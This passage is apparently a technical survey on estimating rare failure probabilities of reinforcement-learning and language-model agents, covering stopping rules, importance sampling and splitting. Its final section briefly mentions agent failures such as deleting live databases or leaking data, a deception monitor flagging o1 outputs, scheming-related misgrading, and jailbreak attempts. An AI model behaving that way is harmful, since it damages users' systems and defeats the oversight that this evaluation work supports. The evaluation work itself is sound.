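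Real training runs lie in between, so a full Bayesian analysis needs a prior on how the failure probability changes from one checkpoint to the next, and developers will rarely have good evidence for one. The easy alternative is to give every checkpoint a uniform prior and stop when the posterior probability of meeting the threshold reaches 95%. This requires only one fewer clean episode than the uncorrected test, so if 50 checkpoints each have a failure probability equal to the threshold, there is still about a 92% chance that at least one will pass.

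Belzner and Wirsing test each frozen policy with a uniform prior, checking the posterior after every episode. They accept the policy when the probability that it meets the limit reaches 98%, and reject it when that probability falls to 2%. They say the 98% threshold bounds the rate of false results at 2%. This is true on average if policies really follow the uniform prior, but not for every policy.

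With a limit of 85% safe episodes, a policy passes after 24 safe episodes in a row. A policy that is safe exactly 85% of the time has a 0.0202 probability of passing in its first 24 episodes. That already uses up the allowed 2%, and the policy can still pass later if one of those episodes is unsafe. In one of the paper's tasks, the training run includes about 60 of these tests. If training had stopped at the first pass and all 60 policies had been exactly at the limit, the chance of stopping would have been at least 70%.

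A developer with a well-supported prior for the whole run can use it and avoid the correction. Without such a prior, dividing the error level is safer because it works for any sequence of checkpoints.

### What happens to reliability during training

If failure probability decreased steadily during training, the last checkpoint would always be the safest, and the stopping rule would be easier to apply. Uesato and colleagues tested whether it did by running 50 checkpoints of their standing humanoid for 160,000 episodes each. The checkpoints were evenly spaced through training, excluding the early part, when the humanoid fell often.

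Unlike return, which usually rises fairly steadily in standard tasks, reliability went up and down over the run, and the final agent was a poor choice. The likely explanation, according to the paper, is that falls had become too rare for the training algorithm to learn from.

Only two of the 50 checkpoints never fell in 160,000 episodes. For a single checkpoint chosen in advance, that result gives an upper bound of about 0.000019 on the probability of falling. Picking out the two because of their results amounts to running 50 tests, so the corrected bound of about 0.000043 applies instead.

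In a separate experiment, they tried to find the most reliable of the 50 checkpoints with a smaller testing budget. With plain Monte Carlo, 36 of them never failed during testing, so the tester could only choose among them at random. Even 500,000 episodes, more than were used in training, were not enough to identify the best ones. With their rare-event method, described in the next section, they chose a checkpoint that was more than three times as reliable.

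A stopping rule could still work despite that result, because it doesn't have to find the best checkpoint. A tester with a threshold of 0.001 could accept a reliable agent without knowing how it ranks against other checkpoints. Lower thresholds are harder to test. At 10^-5, each of 50 tests, corrected for multiple comparisons, would need about 691,000 episodes without a failure, more than twice as many as the agent trained on.

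The return itself can also peak at a different time from the one the training curve suggests. In the PyDSMC paper, Gros and colleagues trained agents on Racetrack and on a grid-navigation task, and ran separate evaluation episodes after every training step. The training curve and the evaluations peaked at clearly different times, and an agent chosen at the training curve's peak performed much worse than the best one available. The two curves did agree in some runs, but Gros and colleagues had to search specifically for those. They say that evaluating after every step often takes too much computation, and recommend evaluating at regular intervals instead.

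A developer who builds a stopping rule on PyDSMC should change its default settings. For the agent that often stood still, the tool used the textbook interval and reported a collision probability of 0, with an interval from 0 to 0, after 1,000 episodes. A rule that stopped training when the interval's upper end fell below p* would have accepted this agent for any positive p*. A valid one-sided 95% upper bound after 1,000 episodes without a collision is about 0.003.

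### Testing to stop and testing to steer

Test results can also change how training continues. *Evaluation stages* pause training at regular intervals, test the current policy from many starting states by statistical model checking, then direct training towards the states where the policy does badly. The algorithm can start more episodes in those states or learn more often from stored experience that began there.

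*Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025) extends this with a method called RARE. The earlier version needed a task with many different starting states, but RARE also saves states that the agent reaches during an episode and can restart from them later. Every 10,000 episodes, it tests the policy from the normal starting states and from a selection of the saved ones.

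RARE chooses which states to go back to by estimating the *regret*, which is the gap between the current policy's performance and the best possible. The best possible performance is unknown, so RARE uses the best result so far from nearby states. It doesn't rely on failures alone because some states are dangerous for any policy. On a Racetrack map with narrow passages where even a perfect driver would sometimes crash, a version without this estimate spent too much of its training in those passages.

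On one map, agents trained with RARE reached the goal with probability 0.74, compared with 0.65 for Go-Explore, which also restarts from saved states, and 0.50 for standard deep Q-learning. On the simplest map, RARE did about as well as the other methods.

The tests inside RARE are too imprecise for deciding whether to accept an agent at a low threshold, since they estimate the probability of success only to within 0.05. They also start from states chosen for being difficult or unfamiliar, so the share of failures is not the failure probability p from normal starts. These limitations matter little for choosing where to train, because a wrong estimate only directs some training to less useful states. Gros and colleagues measured the finished agents separately, to within 0.01.

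SNES, Belzner and Wirsing's algorithm, had mixed results from steering. In one task, the agent had to reach a target while avoiding an obstacle. It met the limit easily, since the fastest route also left less time for a collision. In another task, the agent had to follow a randomly moving particle closely without colliding with it too often. Confidence in the frozen policies increased during training, but the algorithm could still produce policies that broke the limit later, because staying close earned more reward. A policy that passes midway through training is therefore worth saving, particularly when safety and reward conflict.

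These experiments use tests in different ways, but a fixed training length ends the run in all of them:

| Experiment | When it tests | What the results do | What ends training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 humanoid checkpoints | After training | Select a checkpoint | A fixed number of updates |
| PyDSMC training curves | After every training step | Measure agents and help to select one | A fixed number of steps |
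| SNES, running count | Throughout training | Steer between safety and reward | 60,000 or 20,000 episodes |
| SNES, frozen policies | Every 1,000 episodes | Report whether the policy meets the limit | 60,000 or 20,000 episodes |
| RARE | Every 10,000 episodes | Steer training towards weak states | 100,000 or 40,000 episodes |

Fixed training lengths make sense in research for comparing algorithms after the same amount of training. A developer who wants one acceptable agent has more reason to stop on a threshold, and can also use the failures from each test to steer further training, as long as the next checkpoint is tested on fresh episodes and the developer counts every test that could have ended the run. Some methods, covered in a later section, train until they find a proof that the failure probability is low enough.

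## Finding and weighting rare failures in simulated control

A failure-free test at a threshold of 10^-5 takes about 300,000 episodes, most of which have starts that are easy for the robot. A tester can instead use *importance sampling*, which means running the difficult starts more often than they normally occur, then correcting for this when estimating the failure probability.

### How importance sampling works

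The tester draws starts from a new distribution, the *proposal*, in place of the usual one. Write p_X(x) for the usual probability of start x, and q(x) for its probability under the proposal. An episode from x gets the weight W = p_X(x)/q(x), so a start that the proposal draws 50 times as often as usual counts one fiftieth as much. After n episodes, the estimate is

p̂ = (1/n) × Σ W_t C_t,

where C_t is 1 if episode t failed and 0 if it did not.

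The estimate is unbiased, which means that its average over many repeated tests is the true failure probability. To see why, write f(x) for the probability that the agent fails from start x. The average contribution of an episode is

Σ q(x) × [p_X(x)/q(x)] × f(x) = Σ p_X(x) f(x) = p.

The proposal cancels out, provided that q(x) is above zero wherever the agent can fail. (For continuous starts, the sums become integrals.) It does not cancel out of the variance, which is

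(1/n) × [Σ p_X(x)² f(x)/q(x) − p²].

A good proposal distribution q keeps the variance small by drawing failure-prone starting states often. If q draws some of them too rarely, dividing by a tiny q(x) makes the variance very large.

Suppose that 1% of the walking robot's starts are awkward. It falls from these 10% of the time and never falls from the others, so p is 0.001. In 10,000 ordinary episodes, it falls about 10 times. If the tester takes half the starts from the awkward group, it falls about 500 times, each with a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and the estimate is again 500 × 0.02/10,000 = 0.001. Having 500 falls instead of 10 makes the estimate much more precise:

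| Share of episodes with awkward starts | Weight of each fall | Episodes to estimate p within 10% (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 3.8 million |
| 1% (plain Monte Carlo) | 1 | 384,000 |
| 50% | 0.02 | 7,300 |
| 100% | 0.01 | 3,500 |

In the top row, the tester guesses wrong and draws awkward starts a tenth as often as usual, and so needs ten times as many episodes as plain Monte Carlo.

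### Which starts to test most

In practice, some starts are more dangerous than others, and Uesato and colleagues derive how often to draw each one. Only the sum Σ p_X(x)² f(x)/q(x) in the variance depends on the proposal. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

(Σ p_X(x) √f(x))² ≤ [Σ p_X(x)² f(x)/q(x)] × [Σ q(x)].

The last factor is 1 because probabilities add up to 1, so the left-hand side is the smallest value the sum can take. The sum takes that value under the best proposal, where q(x) is proportional to p_X(x) √f(x), the start's usual probability times the square root of its failure probability.

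The square root rule reduces how much a single fall from a safer start can move the estimate, compared with sampling in proportion to f(x) itself. For example, the robot might always fall from one start and fall 1% of the time from another that is equally common. Sampling in proportion to f(x) would draw the safer start a hundredth as often and give it 100 times the weight, so a single fall there would move the estimate a lot. The square root rule draws it a tenth as often and gives it 10 times the weight.

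If the start alone decided the outcome, f(x) would always be 0 or 1 and the square root would make no difference. The best proposal would then draw only starts that lead to failure. Every episode would have a weight of p, so one episode would give the right answer. But the tester would already have to know p to construct that proposal. When outcomes are random, some variance remains even under the best proposal.

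### Learning from weaker agents

The tester doesn't know f(x) and has to estimate it. An agent that falls once in 110,000 episodes gives a neural network almost no failures to learn from, so Uesato and colleagues used failures from earlier in training, when the agent was weaker. The method has five steps:

1. During training, record each episode's start, the stage of training, the amount of exploration noise, and whether the agent failed.
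2. Train a network to predict the failure probability from the start, the stage and the noise. Leave out the earliest episodes, when the agent failed all the time.
3. Draw a start in the usual way and compute the prediction f for the finished agent. Accept the start with probability √f, or else draw another. This *rejection sampling* is cheap because the rejected starts never run.
4. Run the agent from the accepted start. If it fails, add 1/√f to a running total.
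5. After n episodes, divide the total by n and multiply by the average of √f over a large number of ordinary starts.

The last step gives the correct weights without running more episodes. It also means the predictions only need to be right relative to each other. If they are all four times too high, 1/√f is halved and the average of √f doubles, so the estimate does not change. A network trained on weaker agents can therefore overestimate the finished agent's failure probability and still be useful, as long as the same starts are dangerous for both the weaker agents and the finished one.

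To find a single failure, Uesato and colleagues drew 10,000 random starts for the humanoid, or 1,000 for a simulated racing car, and ran the agent only from the start with the highest predicted chance of failure. They repeated this until the agent failed.

| Task | Plain Monte Carlo | With the failure predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Find a first failure, driving (median of five agents) | 1,000 episodes | 5 episodes |
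| Find a first failure, humanoid (median of five agents) | 110,000 episodes | 33 episodes |
| Estimate p within a factor of three, driving | 11,000 episodes | 750 episodes |
| Estimate p within a factor of three, humanoid | 510,000 episodes | 15,000 episodes |

For the humanoid, the search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, instead of 77 hours. Estimation improved less, by factors of about 14 and 34, because an estimate has to include every type of dangerous start in the right proportion, while a search can keep returning to one type. The same estimator identified the more reliable humanoid checkpoint in the experiment in the previous section.

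The estimates in the table came within a factor of three of the true failure rate in 95% of repeated runs. Uesato and colleagues could check this because they had also measured the humanoid's failure rate with 20 million ordinary episodes. A tester who needs importance sampling to save episodes won't have such a measurement.

An independent test supports the search results. In *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022) trained a car to brake before an obstacle on a road with slippery patches. Finding a failure took 30,298 ordinary episodes on average, compared with 24 using a failure predictor and 6 using a model that generated new starting conditions similar to those of past failures. However, the predictor's quality varied a lot between training runs. Policies don't improve steadily during training, so earlier failures were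 sometimes a poor guide to those of the finished agent.

### Driving and robot tests since 2018

Later methods also control what happens during an episode, such as gusts of wind or sensor errors. Each episode's weight is then the product of one ratio per step, so weights vary more in longer episodes. If each step's ratio varies independently by about 10% around 1, the product typically varies by a factor of about 1.6 over 20 steps and about 24 over 1,000. A few episodes with huge weights can then dominate the estimate.

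In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) reduce this problem by training a network to choose the disturbance at each step based on the current state. They tested it on a pendulum, a car at a crosswalk and two aircraft systems, with failure probabilities between 2 × 10^-5 and 7 × 10^-5 and episodes of 20 to 200 steps. With 50,000 episodes per estimate, the average error was between 6% and 18%, compared with 28% to 81% for plain Monte Carlo. The reference values came from 10 million ordinary episodes. For the pendulum, this means about 200 failures, so its reference value is itself uncertain by about 7%.

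He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, use importance sampling to test a policy trained by reinforcement learning for the Go2, a four-legged robot. At each simulated step, their program picks a bump or dip in the ground from 10,000 options, using a learned risk score to pick dangerous ones more often. From about 120,000 weighted episodes, they estimated a failure probability of 3.58 × 10^-4 for the original policy and 1.47 × 10^-4 after further training. This method produced at least 681 failures of the original policy, compared with about 43 expected from ordinary testing over the same number of episodes.

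He et al. also used this risk score to select training data and to decide when the robot should switch to a specially trained policy. If the score misses a danger, the robot may never train for it, may not switch policies when it occurs, and may seldom face it in the test.

They also tested a physical robot arm that puts a banana on a plate. Its 50 weighted trials had an *effective sample size* of 12.44, so they were about as informative as 12 equally weighted trials. The estimated failure rate fell from 11.15% (95% interval 6.22% to 16.72%) to 3.72% (1.31% to 6.63%).

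Failures are harder to find in commercial systems. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the planning software of a self-driving truck as another vehicle cut in front of it. The truck had no collisions in 2,000 ordinary simulations with random sensor errors. They then trained a reinforcement learning adversary to choose the errors, and the truck crashed in 94.6% of 300 episodes. A second method, which trains a generative model on the most dangerous errors found so far, caused crashes in 3.1% of episodes. Its crashes were more varied and came from more likely sensor errors, whereas the adversary tended to repeat a single pattern.

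Both methods chose sensor errors to cause crashes, and Warner and colleagues did not reweight the results, so neither percentage is the truck's failure rate. The 2,000 ordinary simulations limit that rate to at most about 0.15% at 95% confidence, under the assumed sensor noise. The searches give engineers examples of crashes to fix, but they do not lower this bound.

### Splitting a rare failure into likelier steps

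*Splitting*, also called *subset simulation*, estimates a small probability as a product of larger ones. For the walking robot, the tester could use the lowest torso height in an episode as a danger score, with a fall at 1 metre:

1. Run 1,000 ordinary episodes. Suppose that in a tenth of them the torso dips below 1.2 metres.
2. Keep those 100 episodes and copy them until there are 1,000 again. Make small random changes to each copy's start and noise and rerun it, keeping the change only if the torso still dips below 1.2 metres. This step uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard method that keeps the episodes in the right proportions.
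3. Suppose that a tenth of the new episodes dip below 1.1 metres. Copy and change those in the same way.
4. Suppose that a tenth of the resulting episodes dip below 1 metre.

The estimated failure probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. If the episodes at each level were independent, its relative standard error would be about 16% after 3,000 episodes. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 37,000 episodes for the same precision. For a probability of 10^-6, splitting would take six levels and 6,000 episodes, with a relative standard error of 23%, while plain Monte Carlo would need about 18 million episodes. In practice, the reduction in episodes is smaller, because copies resemble each other and may need several reruns before they differ enough.

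The tester can choose the levels as the simulations run. In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) set each level by discarding a fixed share of the safest simulations. They applied this to OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system, and estimated a rate of one failure per 1,250 miles, using about a hundredth of the simulations that standard methods would need.

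Splitting needs a graded danger score. If the tester records only whether the robot fell, there are no intermediate levels, and the first step is as rare as the failure. The score also has to rise as the robot approaches failure. Torso height would be a poor choice if most falls came from sudden trips at full height, because most episodes with a low torso would be harmless crouches.

Uesato and colleagues said they didn't try splitting because they lacked a graded score. But they defined a fall as the head dropping below a fixed height, so they could have used head height as the score. Their experiments don't show whether that would have worked. In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) learn a score from labelled examples of failures and successes instead of designing one by hand. They tested this on image classification and language models, not control.

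The *cross-entropy method* also uses a danger score, but it produces a proposal for importance sampling. The tester picks a family of distributions, such as bell curves over the strength of a gust, and draws samples. The method then fits the distribution to the most dangerous samples, and repeats the sampling and fitting until failures are common. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) notes that splitting needs no such family and works better with many random inputs.

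### When the proposal misses a way of failing

Estimates of failure probability can agree closely between runs and still be far too low. Delecki and colleagues' pendulum can fall left or right, but the cross-entropy method learned to push it in only one direction. Its estimates were 54% too low on average and varied by only about 5 percentage points between runs. Plain Monte Carlo produced about one failure per run, so its estimates varied by around 100 percentage points, and a tester comparing the methods by agreement between runs would have trusted the cross-entropy method.

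The same thing can happen with the walking robot. Suppose it also falls 10% of the time from another 1% of starts, which the tester doesn't know about, so the true failure probability is 0.002. A tester who draws only the known awkward starts will estimate the probability at about 0.001. After 3,500 episodes, the 95% interval will run from about 0.0009 to 0.0011.

Giving the unknown starts a tiny chance of being drawn makes the estimate unbiased again but hardly helps. If the proposal draws them once in a million episodes, more than 99% of 3,500-episode tests will never include one and will still give an estimate of about 0.001. If one does appear and the robot falls, its weight of 10,000 adds 2.9 to the estimate, although a probability cannot exceed 1. The estimate is right on average only because these rare overestimates balance the usual underestimates.

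Splitting can also miss failures. When a system can fail in several ways, the copied samples can become trapped near one of them, as Kanjilal and Bect (2026) explain in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*. They choose levels that keep samples heading in several directions. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines splitting with importance sampling for the same kind of problem. More samples also help, but no method can copy a type of near-failure that never appears among its first samples.

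One precaution is to mix ordinary episodes into the proposal. If half of 10,000 episodes have ordinary starts, about 50 will come from the unknown group of awkward starts, and the robot will fall in about five of those. Each of these falls has a weight of 2, so the tester is very likely to notice the problem. But if the unknown group is 100 times rarer, about 95% of such tests will still produce no falls from it, because ordinary episodes find an unknown way of failing no faster than plain testing does.

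Uesato and colleagues suggest running plain Monte Carlo alongside the guided test. If the plain test finds several failures, the tester uses its estimate, and otherwise uses the guided one. This at most doubles the number of episodes. However, if the failure probability p is 10^-5, a plain test of 15,000 episodes will find no failures 86% of the time, so it usually can't show whether the guided estimate is too low.

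They also argue that plain testing often has little chance of finding any failure on a practical budget, so any guided search is a large improvement. This argument is convincing for finding and fixing failures, but less so for deciding whether to accept an agent, because an estimate that is precise but too low could lead a developer to release an unsafe agent.

### From an estimate to an upper bound

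A threshold test needs an upper confidence bound. The Clopper-Pearson bound does not apply to weighted episodes, because one failure might count as 0.02 and another as 2. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive a bound that does. They mix a share 1 − α of ordinary starts into the proposal, so no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). With confidence 1 − δ, the failure probability is then at most

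p̂ + √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) + 7 ln(2/δ) / [3(n − 1)(1 − α)],

where V is the sample variance of the weighted outcomes. The middle term shrinks if the proposal is good. The last term does not depend on the results, so it sets a minimum value for the bound even if the agent never fails.

The table compares this bound with plain testing for a threshold of 0.001 and an error level of 5%. The figures apply if the robot falls only from the known 1% of awkward starts, and the guided test draws half its starts from that group and half in the usual way.

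| Robot | Episodes, plain testing | Episodes, importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Never falls | 2,995 | 17,200 |
| Half the threshold (90% chance of passing) | 25,500 | 39,400 |
| 90% of the threshold (90% chance of passing) | 820,000 | 255,000 |

Importance sampling helps only in the last row, where the tester has to measure a known weakness precisely, as Dietrich and colleagues did in their experiments. For a simulated quadrotor with a failure probability of about 0.0137, a million episodes with importance sampling gave an upper bound of 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 from plain testing.

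A better formula could reduce the 17,200 episodes in the top row, but not below 2,995 without an assumption about where the robot falls. For any proposal, some set of starts makes up 0.1% of ordinary episodes and at most 0.1% of test episodes. A robot that falls from exactly those starts has a failure probability of 0.001, and the tester needs at least 2,995 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing it fall. The same argument applies to splitting and the cross-entropy method, because the danger score may not point to those starts.

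The test can be far shorter if the tester assumes that the robot never falls from the other 99% of starts. They then only have to show that it falls from the awkward ones less than 10% of the time, which takes 29 episodes without a fall. The shorter test is valid only if the assumption is correct. A robot that never falls from the known awkward starts but always falls from a different 1% would pass every time, even though its failure probability is ten times the threshold.

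The other methods described here don't provide a valid upper bound by themselves. A search doesn't estimate a failure rate. The weights in Uesato et al.'s estimator have no fixed limit unless the tester sets a minimum for the predictions or mixes in ordinary starts. He et al. compute intervals by *bootstrapping* (resampling the observed episodes many times), which can't account for a type of failure that never occurred in the test.

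For splitting, Wang and colleagues prove a limit on how far the estimate can rise above the true probability. At 95% confidence, the true probability is at least a twentieth of the estimate, but the guarantee gives no upper bound on the true probability, which a threshold test needs.

A developer who plans to stop training once the failure probability is below a threshold can still use these methods to save time before the formal test. A guided search of a few dozen episodes may reveal a weakness that a plain test would take 100,000 episodes to find, and the developer can keep training until the search stops finding serious problems. Like screening with ordinary episodes, the search does not use up any of the formal test's error level.

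## Estimating rare failures of language-model agents

A language model can also work as an agent. It reads a task, writes text or code, calls tools such as a web browser or a command line, reads the results and continues. Developers now train these agents heavily by reinforcement learning. Like the walking robot, the agents can fail badly on rare occasions. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives examples such as deleting a company's live database, leaking private data or making an irreversible payment.

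The agent's state is all the text so far, including the task and the tools' outputs. Its action is the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. The policy is the model, which gives every possible next token a probability and draws one according to those probabilities. An episode is one complete run.

Popular language models run far more often than any robot. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a figure of 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. If one answer in a million were harmful, users would receive 2,500 harmful answers a day. Verifying a failure rate of at most one in a million takes 3 million runs without a failure. At ten minutes each, those runs would take 57 years one after another, although a developer can run many at once.

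Someone also has to decide whether each run failed. The height of the torso determines this for the walking robot, but deciding whether an agent misled its user requires interpretation. People can't read millions of runs, so another language model often judges them.

Developers currently estimate failure rates mostly by running the model many times and counting the failures. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) give several examples in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. OpenAI's deception monitor flagged 0.17% of its o1 model's answers to about 100,000 synthetic prompts. Another study found no misgrading in 2,800 runs of a model trained against scheming. By the zero-failure rule, this shows only that the misgrading rate is at most about 0.1%.

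### What the tester knows exactly

A tester with full access to a model can see the probability of every token it writes. Multiplying these probabilities gives the exact probability of the whole output for that prompt (the text given to the model).

In a run with tools, the replies from websites and programs also have probabilities, which the tester doesn't know. This doesn't prevent importance sampling. If the tester changes only the model, the tools' replies contribute the same factor to the run's probability before and after the change, so they cancel. The weight of a run is then

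W = Π p(yₜ | everything before) / q(yₜ | everything before),

where the product covers the agent's own tokens yₜ, p is the original model and q is the changed one.

Long runs make the weights unstable. With the same 10% variation per step as in the robot example, the weights would typically vary by a factor of about 22,000 over 10,000 tokens. Changing the model only at a few decisive steps would keep them more stable.

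The tester doesn't know who will use the agent or what they will ask for. The agent's overall failure probability is an average over all the tasks users give it, just as the robot's is an average over starting states. But many of the methods below estimate the failure probability for only one prompt, chosen by the tester. Suppose the failure probability is 10^-9 on every ordinary task, but one task in a million comes from someone who tries to make the agent fail and succeeds half the time. The overall failure probability is then about 5 × 10^-7, or 500 times the probability for an ordinary task.

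### Rare outputs and risky queries

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies the simpler problem of estimating how often a language model outputs a particular token when its input is drawn from a specified distribution. The model always outputs its most likely next token, so all the randomness comes from the input.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses the same set-up and describes the weaknesses of the earlier methods. Importance sampling over input texts often found no text that produced the rarest tokens, so it estimated their probability as zero. Another method used *activations*, the numbers the model computes on the way to its output. It split each activation into two parts and recombined parts from different inputs, so n inputs gave n² combinations. The method assumes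 that the two parts are independent, which they may not be, and it tended to overestimate the rarest probabilities.

Jones and colleagues studied deployment more directly in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). Each query has its own probability of producing a bad answer, and a service that receives more queries will receive some riskier ones. They used the most failure-prone queries in a small sample to forecast the highest probability of a bad answer among many more queries.

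The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. In one standard form, the tester gives each query a score s = −ln(−ln p), which rises with its failure probability p. The assumption is that, for high scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above s falls along a straight line:

ln Pr(score > s) = b − a × s.

The highest score among n queries will be roughly where this share equals 1/n. Solving for p gives

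p_max(n) ≈ exp(−c × n^(−1/a)), with c = e^(−b/a).

The tester estimates a and b from the highest scores in the sample. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries typically has a failure probability of 10^-6, and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10^-5. Every tenfold increase in n then multiplies ln p_max by 5/6, so the riskiest of a million queries should have a failure probability of about 0.0013.

This works only if the line stays straight beyond the sample and real users send the same mix of queries. If the model fails half the time on a kind of query that makes up one in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none of that kind. In that case the tester would still forecast a maximum of 0.0013, but a million real queries would include about 100 of that kind, and the model would fail on about 50 of them.

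### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Yang and colleagues' method, Iterative Unalignment, is a form of importance sampling. It trains a copy of the model to produce the chosen failure more often, with a penalty for moving too far from the original's token probabilities. The tester then samples from the copy and reweights the results.

The copy produces almost no failures at first, so it can't learn from them. Its training therefore rewards a related signal, such as the probability of writing a delete command. A signal that also covers harmless runs only wastes some samples, but one that leaves out a way of failing is worse because it can make the estimate too low. For example, an agent might also destroy data by overwriting it, and a copy trained only on delete commands could miss this.

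To check the method, Yang and colleagues needed events with known probabilities. They mostly used simple events, such as a particular word appearing in an output of up to 50 tokens. To measure the probability of such an event, they took ordinary outputs and added up the probability that the word would come next at each position until it first appeared. Each output then gives some information even if the word never appears, so they could measure probabilities as low as 10^-9.

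The same calculation could help with an agent that fails by producing a single token, such as a "yes" that approves a payment. But it would still need many runs if the agent were likely to approve the payment only after a rare earlier step.

The experiments covered 319 events on two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2. The table shows how many GPT-2 outputs each method needed to get 95% of its estimates within a factor of ten of the reference rate. The first row is an average over ten events.

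| Event | Reference rate | Outputs, plain sampling | Outputs from the trained copy | Saving in computing time, including training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word in 50 tokens | 10^-8 to 10^-7 | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 times |
| Three words in order, in 10 tokens | 1.25 × 10^-6 | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
| Three words in any order, in 10 tokens | 3.7 × 10^-6 | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times |
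| Three words in order, in 10 tokens | 1.03 × 10^-4 | 29,000 | 256 | 0.42 times |

In the last row, training the copy made the method use more than twice as much computation as plain sampling. The method is therefore of little use for a threshold like the walking robot's 0.001, and it saves less computation as events become more complicated. An error of a factor of ten is also large for a threshold test, since an agent with an estimated rate of 10^-7 could have a true rate of 10^-6.

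ALE, the method of Reichherzer and colleagues, starts from two saved versions of a model, one from before and one from after some training that made a failure rarer. That suits a developer who already has checkpoints from a training run. ALE works as follows:

1. Use the difference between the two versions to define a series of models that fail more and more often.
2. Sample from the series without labelling the outputs, and use the changes in token probabilities to choose a model that fails often enough to measure.
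3. Label 1,024 outputs from that model and count the failures.
4. Calculate how quickly each failing output becomes more likely along the series. The average over the failures gives the slope of the logarithm of the failure rate.
5. Follow a straight line with that slope back to the two original versions.

In one test, Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, had to complete a function that compares two secret tokens. It failed if it used a plain comparison, whose running time can leak information about the secret. A sample of 2,000 outputs from each version usually contained no failures, and measuring both failure rates directly took a few hundred thousand outputs. In one batch from the chosen model in the series, 124 of 1,024 outputs failed.

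Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE's estimates of 41 failure rates, some as low as a few in 100,000, with direct counts. The estimates were within a factor of three of the counts in 37 cases, and the typical error was a factor of about 1.4. For the short expressions, ALE needed about 3,600 outputs per case, of which 1,024 had to be labelled.

They also reweighted the same outputs by importance sampling. This worked well on short expressions, which fail in only one way. On one longer programming task, none of the original model's failing programs appeared in the batch. The reweighted estimate was 77 times too low, and the top of its 95% interval was a fiftieth of the direct count. ALE's straight-line estimate was 31% too high on that task. On another task it was about eight times too low, and its interval also excluded the direct count. A developer who relied on such a low estimate could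 accept a model whose failure probability is well above the threshold.

### Splitting while the model writes

Liu and colleagues' Weighted Ensemble leaves the model unchanged. It pauses a batch of outputs at several points, copies those that seem more likely to end in failure, and drops some of the others. This is a form of splitting, with weights that keep the estimate unbiased.

Suppose that 100 partly written answers each have a weight of 0.01, and five of them look risky. The tester generates 50 continuations from the risky group and 50 from the rest. The 50 from the risky group share its total weight of 0.05 equally, so each has a weight of 0.001. If three of them are harmful and none of the others are, the estimated failure probability is 0.003.

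Liu and colleagues tested this on a small model, TinyStories-33M, and used a classifier to label its stories as toxic or not. For one opening, about 1.24 stories in 100,000 were toxic. The best versions of Weighted Ensemble needed about half as many samples as plain sampling for the same precision. A version that used only the classifier's score to choose which stories to copy needed more than twice as many as plain sampling.

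The paper reports average errors of 1% to 4% for its better versions, but these figures make the method look more precise than it is. The reference rate came from about a million ordinary stories, only 13 of which were toxic, so it is uncertain by about 28%. The small errors are also for an average over 40 repeated tests, while single estimates from 14,336 stories varied by more than the rate being estimated.

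Weighted Ensemble has an advantage if the developer later changes the definition of failure. The samples come from the original model, so the tester can relabel them and recalculate the estimate. When Liu and colleagues widened their definition of a toxic story, most versions of their method gave estimates within a few per cent of the new rate. Two methods that had steered the model towards stories meeting the old definition gave estimates about 60% too low.

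Parulekar and Liu's method, GA-AMLS, applies splitting to the model's activations. They tested it on transformers (the usual type of language model) with one to four layers, estimating token probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. The method draws activations from a fitted distribution, which may differ from the activations that real inputs produce. GA-AMLS was often more accurate than the older recombination method when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. The older method could do better when underestimates counted much more, because it tended to overestimate. A developer deciding whether to release an agent may prefer overestimating its probability of failure to underestimating it.

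In SCARCE, a splitting method by Wang and colleagues, the tester explicitly assumes what fraction of users try to *jailbreak* the model, that is, get it to break its safety rules. The method then estimates the chance of a violation at each of five turns in a conversation. With at least one attacker per 1,000 users, its average error was 2.6%, although the reference rates were uncertain by about 28%. The tester still has to guess the fraction of attackers, but can see how the estimate changes with it.

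### A guaranteed lower bound

Nazeri and colleagues avoid statistical error by adding up the exact probabilities of the harmful outputs their program finds. The program searches a tree of possible outputs that branches at each token, exploring the branches that seem most likely to become harmful. Finding more harmful outputs can only raise the total, so the total is always a lower bound on the true failure probability.

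In one experiment, the program found a lower bound of about 6 × 10^-7 on the probability that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model would give a harmful answer to a single harmful request. With the same budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling produced no harmful answers and gave an upper bound of about 5%. The lower bound can prove that a model fails a very strict threshold, but not that it passes one.

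In principle, the same tree could also provide an upper bound, equal to 1 minus the total probability of the outputs found to be harmless. To bring this bound below 0.001, the tester would have to check outputs with a total probability of more than 99.9%. This may be possible when an agent only chooses between "approve" and "reject", but it is hardly possible when the agent writes a page of text.

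| Method | Test cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
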